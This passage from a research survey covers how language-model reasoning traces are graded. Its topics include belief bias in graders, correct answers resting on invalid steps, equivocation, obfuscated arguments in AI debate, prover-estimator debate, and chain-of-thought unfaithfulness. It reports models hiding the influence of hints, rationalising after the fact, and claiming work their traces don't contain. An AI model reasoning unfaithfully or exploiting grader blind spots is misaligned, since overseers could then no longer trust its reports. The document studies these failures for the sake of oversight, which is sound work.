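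Other training methods may encourage the same habit. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compared the rewards from existing methods with independent labels of the steps. The rewards followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the quality of the reasoning, and lucky guesses received about the same reward as good solutions. It is still a conjecture that such training causes belief bias, because Sun and colleagues did not compare models trained in different ways.

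### How often right answers rest on bad steps

Judging steps by the answer can do harm because models in 2025 often reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on IneqMath, a set of 200 new olympiad-level problems. Some involve finding the largest constant that keeps an inequality true, and others involve deciding which of two expressions is larger. A program can check the short answer to either kind, but finding it properly requires something close to a proof.

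A solution passed only if the answer was right and four specialised graders found no fault with the steps. On average, the models answered 43% of the problems correctly, but only 5% of their solutions passed every check. Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% correctly but only 6% of its solutions passed, and for o1 the figures were 62.5% and 8%. The most common fault was a logical gap, found in 85% of solutions. About 60% of solutions generalised from a few examples, for instance by showing that an inequality holds for 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that it always holds.

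These figures depend on automatic graders, and any of the four could fail a sound solution by mistake. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used human experts instead. Thirteen former olympiad contestants and finalists graded 5,062 proofs by six models. When two experts graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

For one part of the corpus, the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer and had the experts check the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores on answers alone, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a valid proof. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar gap from a human evaluation on competition problems, in which models got 80.1% of the answers right but reasoned correctly in only 39.7% of cases.

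The gap has since narrowed. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 66.5% on IneqMath's online leaderboard when only its answers were graded and 47% when its steps were checked too. About 71% of its right answers therefore had no reported fault in their steps, compared with 13% for o1.

A model can also grade ordinary proofs well and still often miss bad arguments for conclusions that look right. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the experts 89.3% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. But it caught only about half of the damaged solutions that Sun and colleagues gave it.

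### When there is no right answer to look up

All of these model results come from mathematics problems with known answers, which a strong model can usually work out for itself. Applying them to questions without an answer key is an inference. On such questions, the grader's own opinion might influence its grades as the right answer did in these experiments. For example, a model grading arguments about who should get the last intensive-care bed might first decide who should get it, then grade any argument that agrees more leniently.

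The syllogism experiments show roughly how much this could matter. Suppose a grader believes one side of a dispute, and each side offers 100 arguments, half of them valid. At the acceptance rates from the third experiment, the grader would pass about 79 of its own side's arguments and 30 of the other side's. Someone who saw only the grades would think the grader's side had much better arguments. If they became more confident in that side's conclusion, they would mostly be adopting the grader's opinion.

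The mathematics experiments couldn't test whether models reject good arguments for conclusions they consider false, because valid steps from true premises can't lead to a wrong answer. In law, ethics and forecasting, sound reasoning often supports conclusions that many people reject, and belief bias may do the most harm there. The students in the syllogism experiments rejected about half of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* applies the same kind of test to language models and reports that their reasoning also depends on what an argument is about.

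Belief bias might also be weaker on open questions. A model with no firm view has less to confirm, and many arguments about medicine or law involve details it would have no view on. But a model that can't settle the answer may lack the knowledge to check the steps. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) raises this problem, noting that reasoning depends on facts about the subject as well as on logic.

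The risk is probably greatest when the grader resembles the model that wrote the argument. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a model is more likely to accept another model's wrong answers when the two tend to produce similar solutions. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models grade their own and each other's proofs, and three of them graded their own proofs least accurately.

### Warning the grader or hiding the conclusion

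Telling a grader to ignore the conclusion doesn't seem to be enough. Sun and colleagues gave the open models a shorter prompt that told them to fail any solution with a logical gap, even if the final answer was right. All four were still much worse at grading solutions than at solving problems. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied a related problem, in which a grader sees an earlier score before giving its own. In the case tested, neither warning the grader nor having it reason step by step reduced the earlier score's influence.

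Giving the grader better evidence may not be enough either. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two graders inspected the same database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One grader had also seen a false report from a supposed expert, and it failed the transfer with a score of 0.70. The other grader gave the transfer 0.99.

Removing misleading information is safer than changing when people see it. In *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, changing the order in which people read an argument had little effect. Their beliefs influenced them just as much, although they reasoned worse in one condition where they saw the conclusion first. Whatever the order, they still had the conclusion in front of them when they decided.

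It is easy to hide a trace's conclusion from a grader judging the early steps, but the last step states that conclusion. For that step, the grader could read the premises and write down what follows from them before seeing the step's conclusion. If the grader wrote "a heart attack is possible" and the step's conclusion is "this is a heart attack", the grader can see that the step claims more than it had inferred from the same premises.

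This still won't help much if the grader can guess the conclusion. A strong model can solve a school mathematics problem without seeing the answer, and a reader of a legal brief usually knows from the first paragraph which side it supports.

### Hiding the later steps

A grader can also work through a trace one step at a time, without seeing later steps. Do and colleagues found that this made GPT-4o more accurate on competition problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses a similar set-up for physics. With one prompt, the grader sees the correct answer and has to identify the first wrong step. With another, it sees neither the answer nor any later steps, and has to estimate the probability that the current step contains the first error.

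Hiding later steps from the grader should be particularly useful when the reasoning has been shuffled. One of the damaged solutions in Sun and colleagues' study concerns a man watching a 52-hour show over five days. It begins by adding 22 hours and 11 hours, but doesn't calculate either figure until later. A grader who has read only the first line is more likely to notice that these numbers are unexplained than one who has read the whole solution and knows where they come from.

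But PRMs that read from left to right already work this way and still missed many of the damaged solutions. The grader also has to check that each step follows from the text before it. Mukherjee and colleagues' premise lists make this check an explicit part of the task, because a premise deleted from the question would be missing from the list.

Human raters can work under the same restrictions. The raters for PRM800K saw the correct final answer, which could have influenced their step labels in the same way. Giving some of them the same solutions without the answer would show how much seeing it affected their labels.

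### Asking about one kind of error at a time

Sheng and colleagues first tried a single language model that judged the answer and all four kinds of error together. On 80 solutions that people had labelled, it agreed poorly with them. They then gave each kind of error its own grader:

| Grader | What it looks for | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Toy cases | General claims based only on examples | 91% |
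| Logical gaps | Missing or unexplained steps | 96% |
| Approximation | Rounded numbers used where exact ones are needed | 96% |
| Computation | Mistakes in arithmetic | 71% |

A narrow question is harder to answer by looking at the conclusion. For example, whether a solution uses 1.414 in place of √2 doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right. The computation grader has a language model turn the arithmetic into a short program and then runs it, so how right the conclusion looks can't affect the calculation itself. Yet this grader agreed with people least often, perhaps because the model sometimes extracted the wrong calculation.

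The comparison is not entirely fair to the single grader. Sheng and colleagues chose the models for the specialised graders using these same labelled solutions, so those graders' agreement figures may be too high. They also based the four categories on mistakes they had already seen in models' solutions to inequality problems. A different kind of mistake could pass all four graders.

Mukherjee and colleagues check each step's logic separately from its mathematics, and the language model judges the mathematics without seeing the rest of the trace. In a legal version, one grader might check whether the argument describes the statute correctly, another whether the facts meet the statute's conditions, and a third whether the stated result follows. The first two could make their checks without knowing that result.

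Using a different model as the grader may also help, but the evidence is mixed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that graders were less likely to accept a model's wrong answers when their own solutions differed from that model's. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that models checking the work of AI agents approved too much of it, even when the checker and the agent came from different model families. In an extreme case, a checker approved an answer that nothing in the agent's record supported. Models may share a general tendency to agree as well as particular beliefs, and changing the grader addresses only the shared beliefs.

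Whichever remedy someone uses, they can test for belief bias without an answer key by replacing an argument's conclusion with the opposite one and having the grader label the earlier steps again. Those steps haven't changed, so their grades should stay the same. If a diagnosis step passes when the trace ends in "operate" and fails when it ends in "do not operate", the grader is responding to the recommendation.

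## When every step passes and the argument still fails

A grader with no belief bias can still pass every step of an argument that fails. The case for trusting an argument whose steps all pass depends on four assumptions:

- The argument succeeds if its starting premises are true and each step follows from them or from earlier steps.
- The grader can see every premise that a step uses.
- Grading errors are rare and independent of one another.
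- Together, the steps answer the question.

If all four conditions hold, the first step is true because it follows from true premises. Each later step is true because it follows from those premises and the steps before it. If the last step answers the question, the answer is right. Lean comes close to meeting these conditions, provided the formal statement matches the question.

Outside formal proof, doubt and labelling errors build up over a long trace. But an argument can fail even when its steps are meant to be certain and the grader is careful.

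### Premises that the grader doesn't see

One example is an algebra problem that *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) used to test language models. The problem is to prove that no group with 396 elements is simple. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape, in which combining two operations gives another and every operation can be undone. A simple group can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number can't be factored.

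Because 396 is 4 × 9 × 11, a group with 396 elements must contain smaller groups, called subgroups, with 4, 9 and 11 elements. Standard theorems guarantee this and limit how many subgroups of each size there can be. If the group is simple, there must be several of each. In one case of its proof, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 counted the elements in all these subgroups and found too many. Every subgroup contains the identity, the operation that changes nothing, so the model left it out of the count.

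| Size of subgroup | Number of subgroups | Other elements in each | Elements counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| 9 | 22 | 8 | 176 |
| 4 | 99 | 3 | 297 |

The total is 593, which is more than 396, so the model declared a contradiction. The arithmetic is right, but the 22 subgroups of size 9, with eight non-identity elements each, contain 176 different non-identity elements only if no two subgroups share one. Two different subgroups of size 11 can share only the identity, because 11 is prime. But two of size 9 could share three elements, including the identity, and two of size 4 could share two. The model never ruled this out, and Jiang, He and colleagues describe the missing argument as difficult and a key part of the problem.

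Such overlaps occur among the symmetries of a regular hexagon. There are 12 symmetries, and the three subgroups of size 4 all contain the half-turn. The model's method would count nine non-identity elements in these subgroups, but there are only seven. Adding the identity and the two other elements of the subgroup of size 3 would bring the count to 12, even though the rotations by 60 and 300 degrees have not been counted.

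A perfect grader would fail the line that counts 297 elements, because nothing in the proof justifies it. Pandit and colleagues told their raters to mark a step incorrect if it uses a result whose conditions aren't met. But the line looks like simple multiplication, and a grader who has seen many similar proofs may assume the missing premise without noticing, much as graders in the Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning study excused deleted steps. The theorem is also true, so a grader can't spot the gap from the conclusion.

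PRMs were particularly poor at noticing missing premises in early 2025. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, planted different kinds of error in correct solutions and scored graders on a scale up to 100. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 73.7 on steps that contradicted established facts but 60.3 on missing conditions. People scored 84.8 and 81.6, a much smaller drop. To notice a missing condition, a grader has to work out what the step needs, because there is no false statement to read.

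A model can also skip the whole proof by citing a result. In another *FATE* example, DeepSeek-R1 had to prove a statement about the symmetries of number systems that extend the fractions. It cited a result and called it a theorem, but the reviewers found that the result was equivalent to the statement itself. A grader who looked up the theorem would find that it is true and might pass the step, although the model had proved nothing.

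Having to define every term can expose an omission. While working on a group with 1,785 elements, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a formula for the total that left out some of them. When it tried to express the formula in Lean, it had to specify which elements it was counting, which led it to correct the omission.

A grader that asks for every premise can reject valid proofs, as Sun found when a strict grader rejected some that relied on specialists' conventions. Under the rule in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), graders should report a gap if filling it would take a new intermediate result, a missing case, a check of a theorem's conditions or a non-routine inference. They would report the possible overlap between subgroups, but not a skipped subtraction in a school problem.

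### A word that changes its meaning

Sometimes all the premises are on the page, but a word in them has two meanings. Suppose a patient in intensive care is on a ventilator, and a model writes:

1. The patient's condition hasn't changed since yesterday, so he is stable.
2. Stable patients can leave intensive care, so he can leave intensive care.

Doctors call a patient "stable" when his condition isn't changing, even if it is critical. A hospital's rule about leaving intensive care would use the word for patients who can manage without that level of support. Each step looks acceptable if the grader reads "stable" in whichever sense fits that step, but no single meaning makes both steps correct.

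| Meaning of "stable" | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| His condition isn't changing | Follows | Relies on a false rule |
| He can manage without intensive care | Doesn't follow | Follows |

Logicians call this equivocation. Grading one step at a time makes it easier to miss. A grader who sees only step 2 and its premises, that the patient is stable and that stable patients can leave, will pass it. Listing the premises doesn't help, because the list repeats the word "stable" without its meaning. Replacing "stable" with its definition in each premise makes it obvious that "his condition hasn't changed since yesterday" doesn't lead to "he can manage without intensive care".

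In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which language models write the sections of a proof separately. They warn that sections that are plausible on their own can fail together because a definition or notation has changed between them.

In a debate, two people or AI systems defend different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement, then later choose whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy, cross-examination, works best with AI debaters, because the organisers can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. The debater must therefore settle on one meaning in advance or risk contradicting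 itself. A grader could similarly have a model define a word after step 1, before it sees how step 2 uses the word.

Some evidence suggests that equivocation can mislead language models, but it comes from older models. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and tried to talk it out of the answer with up to three arguments that used a particular fallacy. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-405B avoided switching to a wrong answer in only 19% of cases when the fallacy was equivocation, compared with an average of 70% across ten fallacies. GPT-4 resisted equivocation in 65% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 92%. The arguments could include invented facts, so ambiguous words may not explain all of the effect. The models also had to defend an answer, which is a different task from grading an argument.

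### Steps that don't add up to an answer

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a trace fails even though the evidence supports every step. Its questions require a model to combine facts from several passages. One question is which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly identified the directors as Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, and Norman Jewison, born in 1926. It stated that Jewison was born first, but then answered "Please Give", which is Holofcener's film.

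Chu and colleagues call a trace locally sound if every substantive step has support from the evidence or the earlier steps. They use two further conditions to judge the response as a whole:

- Alignment means that the trace pursues what the question asks for.
- Closure means that the statements in the trace, taken as true, establish the answer given.

A response is globally sufficient if it has both alignment and closure. A response that is locally sound but globally insufficient falls into the local-global gap. The film answer falls into this gap because it has alignment but lacks closure.

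To avoid mistaking bad questions for bad reasoning, the researchers had two people check 1,300 questions and a third settle disagreements. They kept the 866 questions whose passages supported exactly one answer and where that answer matched the reference. Three models answered each question, giving 2,598 responses. Two annotators labelled each response, and a third settled their disagreements, which happened in almost a third of cases. The annotators judged the steps and the alignment before they saw the model's answer, and saw the reference answer only at the end. This order protected the step labels from the belief bias that seeing an answer can cause.

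In total, 313 responses were globally insufficient, and 145 of these (46.3%) were locally sound. The 145 cases divide into three kinds:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The trace established the right answer, but the model gave a different one | 69 |
| The trace pursued something other than what the question asked | 51 |
| The trace was on target but stopped short of establishing the answer | 25 |

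These 145 cases made up only 7% of the locally sound responses, but the model's final answer was wrong in 132 of them. A grader who labelled every step perfectly would therefore have found nothing wrong with the reasoning behind 27% of the 484 wrong answers.

The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as a step. Chu and colleagues left the final answer out of the trace. If a grader treated the answer "Please Give" as another step, that step would fail, because it doesn't follow from the statement that Jewison was born first. Grading the answer should also catch the 25 unfinished traces. It won't necessarily catch the 51 that pursued the wrong target, because an argument can answer a different question without containing a bad step. The grader has to compare the trace with the question to find those.

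Checking a response against the evidence rarely found these failures. The researchers tested three existing evidence checkers, each set to flag at most 5% of the reliable traces. They also tested two language-model judges, one for alignment and one for closure, that did not see the evidence. The table shows the share of each group that they caught. RAGAS was the best of the three evidence checkers on the gap cases overall.

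| Check | All gap cases (145) | Different answer (69) | Wrong target (51) | Unfinished (25) | Traces with an unsupported step (539) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence (RAGAS) | 11.0% | 8.7% | 9.8% | 20.0% | 40.8% |
| Alignment | 42.1% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 51.8% |
| Closure | 42.8% | 56.5% | 13.7% | 64.0% | 13.7% |

The two judges mostly caught different failures. Together they caught at least 89 of the 145 cases (61%), counting only the better judge's catches for each kind of failure. Using both could also falsely flag as many as 190 of the 1,914 reliable traces (10%), so a person would have to review what the judges flagged.

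A whole-argument check can't replace step grades either. In 371 responses, the trace addressed the question and established its answer but contained at least one unsupported step. Neither judge would flag a wrong answer that follows logically from a false premise.

The three models were fairly small, and larger ones may leave fewer gaps. When GPT-5.6 Sol later graded the same responses, it found the gap less often in Qwen3-32B's responses than in Qwen3-8B's on all three sets of questions. On the hardest set, the rates were 6% and 11%.

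Better steps don't necessarily close the gap. Chu and colleagues trained the models on correct traces in the usual way, which raised accuracy and local soundness. But the average share of responses with the gap also rose, from 5.4% to more than 10%. Some increase is expected, since a response can only have the gap if all its steps are sound. But the training also lowered global sufficiency on average.

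Their own method trains each link separately. Changing a fact in the evidence should change the first step that depends on it, changing the question should change the trace, and changing the trace should change the answer. The method produced the highest average accuracy, 92.8%, and a gap of 6.2%, still slightly higher than before any training.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the cases so far, a careful reader could point to what went wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a harder case, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. They had run debates about physics problems between people, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was.

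RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range in which its smallest factor would have to lie into 1,000 intervals, and states for each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. An opponent who could identify it would have made substantial progress toward factoring the number.

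Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works for any false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and argues for F in two steps: "A is true" and "if A, then F". One of these must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater then picks two more such statements, B and C, and splits each step again:

- if B, then A
- if "if B, then A" is true, then A
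- if C, then "if A, then F"
- if "if C, then 'if A, then F'" is true, then "if A, then F"

The first two lines establish A and the last two establish "if A, then F". If F is false, exactly one of the four lines is false, and each is equally likely to be the one:

| A | B or C | False line |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | First |
| False | B is false | Second |
| True | C is true | Third |
| True | C is false | Fourth |

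After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 lines, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true. A grader who gave every line that probability would be perfectly calibrated, and every line would pass any reasonable threshold. But the argument has no chance of being right, because exactly one line is always false. Multiplying the probabilities gives 37%, which is still much too high because the calculation treats the errors as independent. Edgington's rule is a better guide. The uncertainties of the 1,024 lines add up to 1, so the rule guarantees nothing about the conclusion.

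A judge can't simply reject all arguments of this kind, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. The honest physics arguments had about 30 parts with less than half of the full argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a part to side with the honest debater. Checking a single step rarely distinguishes an honest argument from a dishonest one, because the step will always be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

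A grader who reads every step will find any flaw that is visible on reading the line where it occurs, while a judge who follows only one branch of a debate may miss it. Barnes and Christiano accept that short arguments can be checked this way. But the grader can't test a claim that an interval contains no factor just by reading it. The grader may also flag correct steps. At its false-alarm rate on Hard2Verify, GPT-5 would flag about 60 of the correct steps in a 1,000-step argument, whether or not the argument contained a flaw.

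Barnes and Christiano report that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. People who knew the tactic wrote the arguments, so it is uncertain how often the problem would arise without someone trying to cause it. Training a model to get high step grades could still encourage it, because an argument whose flaw no grader can find would earn full marks.

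### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely the claims are to be true, separately and in combination. The debate then proceeds as follows:

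1. The prover picks one of the claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. If the new probabilities imply a different figure for the claim than the estimator gave before, the prover gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for the wrong one.
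4. The process repeats until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge, and that judgment settles the last round.

Suppose the prover makes ten claims, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can assign each claim a 90% probability of being true, and a zero probability to all ten being true. This rejects the argument without locating the flaw. The prover can gain only by finding a claim whose probability is badly wrong, but it will most likely pick a true claim, for which 90% is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the estimator's error shrinks to about 0.01.

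Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about these rules. In both, d is the number of levels in the argument, and ρ measures how sensitive each conclusion is to errors in the claims beneath it.

An honest prover can win if it knows the right answer to every smaller claim and the argument is not too sensitive. Its expected score is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.

A dishonest prover can't do as well on average. For every prover there is an estimator, using a limited amount of extra computation, that holds its average score to at most

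(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that is right on 80% of questions can therefore earn little more than 80% of the score guaranteed to an honest one. If training leads both sides to play well, the prover does best by giving correct answers.

An argument has sensitivity ρ if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, even if the errors are linked. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Changing this conclusion requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of changing.

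A chain of 20 steps that must all hold is much more fragile. Its ρ is 20, so a 5% chance of error in each step is enough to remove all protection. If the prover knows only a fragile argument for a true claim, these rules will reject that argument because they don't distinguish fragile arguments from obfuscated ones. Mathematical proofs are often fragile, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for the rest. Their approach therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as many scientific and legal ones do.

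The result has other limits. The estimator's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for building one requires already knowing the right answers, so ordinary training would have to find one another way. The proof also assumes that the person who judges the last round does so correctly. Experiments would need to test whether language models trained under these rules behave as the theory predicts.

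The theorem's original preprint defined sensitivity using the wrong kind of probability, which invalidated the main result. Three researchers found the error, corrected it and joined the paper as co-authors. A reader who accepted the definition and checked only the steps built on it could have missed the problem.

### Checks to run beside the step grades

A finished argument needs to be checked as a whole, even after every part has passed. In the system that Lin and colleagues built, a reviewer first checks each section against its assigned task and the sections it relies on. A separate verifier then reads the original problem and the complete proof. It looks for changes in notation, missing cases, a conclusion that doesn't match the problem, and later sections that use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions or treat a conditional result as settled. The system reached 71% on a set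 of research-level theorems, but that figure is for the whole system and doesn't show how much the final reading contributed.

The grading form needs a place to record what the grader finds in this reading. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* lets a grader attach an error to an exact quotation or to the "whole solution". The grader must also explain why the claim fails and how the error affects the final answer. If the solution answers a different question, the grader writes down what the original question required and what the solution addressed instead.

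Barnes and Christiano added a similar check to their debates. Dishonest debaters sometimes made only correct claims that together gave a false impression, which left their opponents with no single claim to challenge. The new rules let an opponent challenge the overall inference by asking which answer is better given everything both sides had said in that round. A grader of legal arguments could likewise ask, after the last step, whether the client has a valid claim if everything in the argument is true.

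The trace also needs to be checked against the question. An alignment judge can do this without seeing the evidence, and a closure judge can compare the answer with the trace. Testing these judges doesn't require an answer key. The alignment judge should reject a trace paired with a slightly different question, and the closure judge should reject a trace paired with a different answer.

A single verdict on the whole trace is also worth having. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that this simple method is hard to beat in many mathematical settings for deciding whether to accept a solution. It is more prone to belief bias than a check of separate steps, so a pass adds little if the conclusion already looks right. The verdict is more useful when it disagrees with the step grades. If every step passes but the whole trace fails, the grader should look for a missing premise,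 a word that changed meaning or a mismatch with the question.

For a long argument, the grader should also record how many steps the conclusion needs. A conclusion that would still hold after losing any single piece of evidence can tolerate some grading errors. If it needs all 200 steps, one undetected error can leave it unsupported, so even when every step passes, there is reason to look for a shorter argument or a formal proof.

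## Why a valid chain of thought may still be unfaithful

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the model's answer, so it can be valid, faithful, both or neither. Grading steps for validity does not establish faithfulness, because a step can follow from its premises without having had any effect on the answer. Even a formal proof shows only that the conclusion follows, not that the model reached it by that route.

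| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A correct calculation that determines the answer | A sound argument that the model drops when someone reverses the question |
| Invalid | A wrong product that leads to a wrong dose | One failed example that the model presents as a general proof |

### An example of each combination

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model a multiple-choice problem about an imaginary people, the Huhulians. 30% of Huhulians own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% own at least four. The researchers then changed the 24% in the trace to 20% and had the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and picked 4.67%. The original trace is valid, and the change of answer is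 evidence that it was also faithful, because the answer depended on the figures in the trace.

A faithful trace can also contain a mistake. In the medicine example, the model multiplied 20 by 15, got 200 mg and went on to a dose of 4 ml. If someone replaces the 200 in the trace with 300 and the model then gives 6 ml, the wrong dose did come from the wrong product, so anyone reading the trace can see what needs correcting.

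*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a valid argument that seems to be unfaithful. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, so the answer is no. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether it is, the model wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the original question and 126 of 200 at the reversed one.

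No single rule explains both answers, so Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model leaned towards "no" and produced reasons afterwards. They acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect what a model recalls, in which case each trace could be an accurate record of its own run. But they found evidence against this explanation: the models' internal activity partly encoded such leanings before the reasoning began. In about 18% of a typical model's inconsistent pairs, the argument also changed while the facts cited stayed the same.

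An argument can be both invalid and unfaithful. A problem from the 2024 Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that n = 1 works. It then tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n above 1. The final answer is correct, but one failed example doesn't rule out the others, and the trace contains no such examination. When Arcuschin and colleagues showed the step to the same model in a new chat, it called the deduction obviously invalid.

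The evidence that this step is unfaithful is weaker than the evidence that it is invalid, because a model that can identify a mistake in a new chat may not have detected it while writing. Still, the trace describes work that it doesn't contain, so it is at best an incomplete account of how the model got its answer.

### Testing what produced the answer

A grader can judge validity by reading the trace and its premises, but to test faithfulness, researchers usually have to change something and see whether the answer changes too. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains why reading isn't enough. A trace is sufficient if it determines the answer, and necessary if the model relied on it to get there. A model can write a sufficient trace but take its answer directly from the question, so the trace only looks like the source of the answer.

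In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model relies on its written reasoning by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Replacing whole traces with rows of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no written reasoning, didn't improve its accuracy. On most of the tasks, larger models relied on their traces less.

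Those figures describe a model that is several generations old. The method also has a weakness with recent models, which often check their own work. If a model corrects an inserted mistake, its answer stays the same, as it would if the model had ignored the trace.

Another method is to plant a hint in the question. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints could change a model's answer without appearing in its trace. Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with models trained to write long traces. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

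Young ran a larger version with 12 openly available models and 498 exam questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with each of several hints that pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times in response to the five kinds of written hint. Young used two methods to decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the trace. The second searched the trace for telltale phrases and used a panel of three language models for unclear cases.

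| What the hint refers to | Acknowledged, by Claude's verdict | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| The opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key that someone accessed without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
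| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. Any trace with a phrase such as "the professor believes" passes the phrase search, even if the model then gives unrelated reasons. Claude checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. By its verdicts, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

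Qwen3.5-27B came seventh by Claude's verdicts and first by the other method, although Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The results therefore don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025, and many traces in 2026 still left out something that had changed the answer.

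### What a missing hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. A trace compresses a very large computation into a few sentences, so it has to omit most of that computation. They tested three small models, whose traces omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. In many of the tests, replacing these traces with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one test it did so in 60%. The models had therefore relied on some of the traces that omitted the hint.

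A hint can also influence the answer by changing the reasoning in the trace. Suppose a model reads that a professor favours answer B, so it recalls facts that support B and reasons from them to B. Those facts helped produce the answer, but the trace doesn't show that the model chose them because of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found statistical evidence that hints influence answers in this way.

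They also had the models write many traces for each question, to see whether at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 traces nearly 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that the other traces were just incomplete. But if each trace had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a user who sees only one trace would usually not learn about the hint. When the hint was in the metadata, writing more traces made little difference, so those omissions look systematic.

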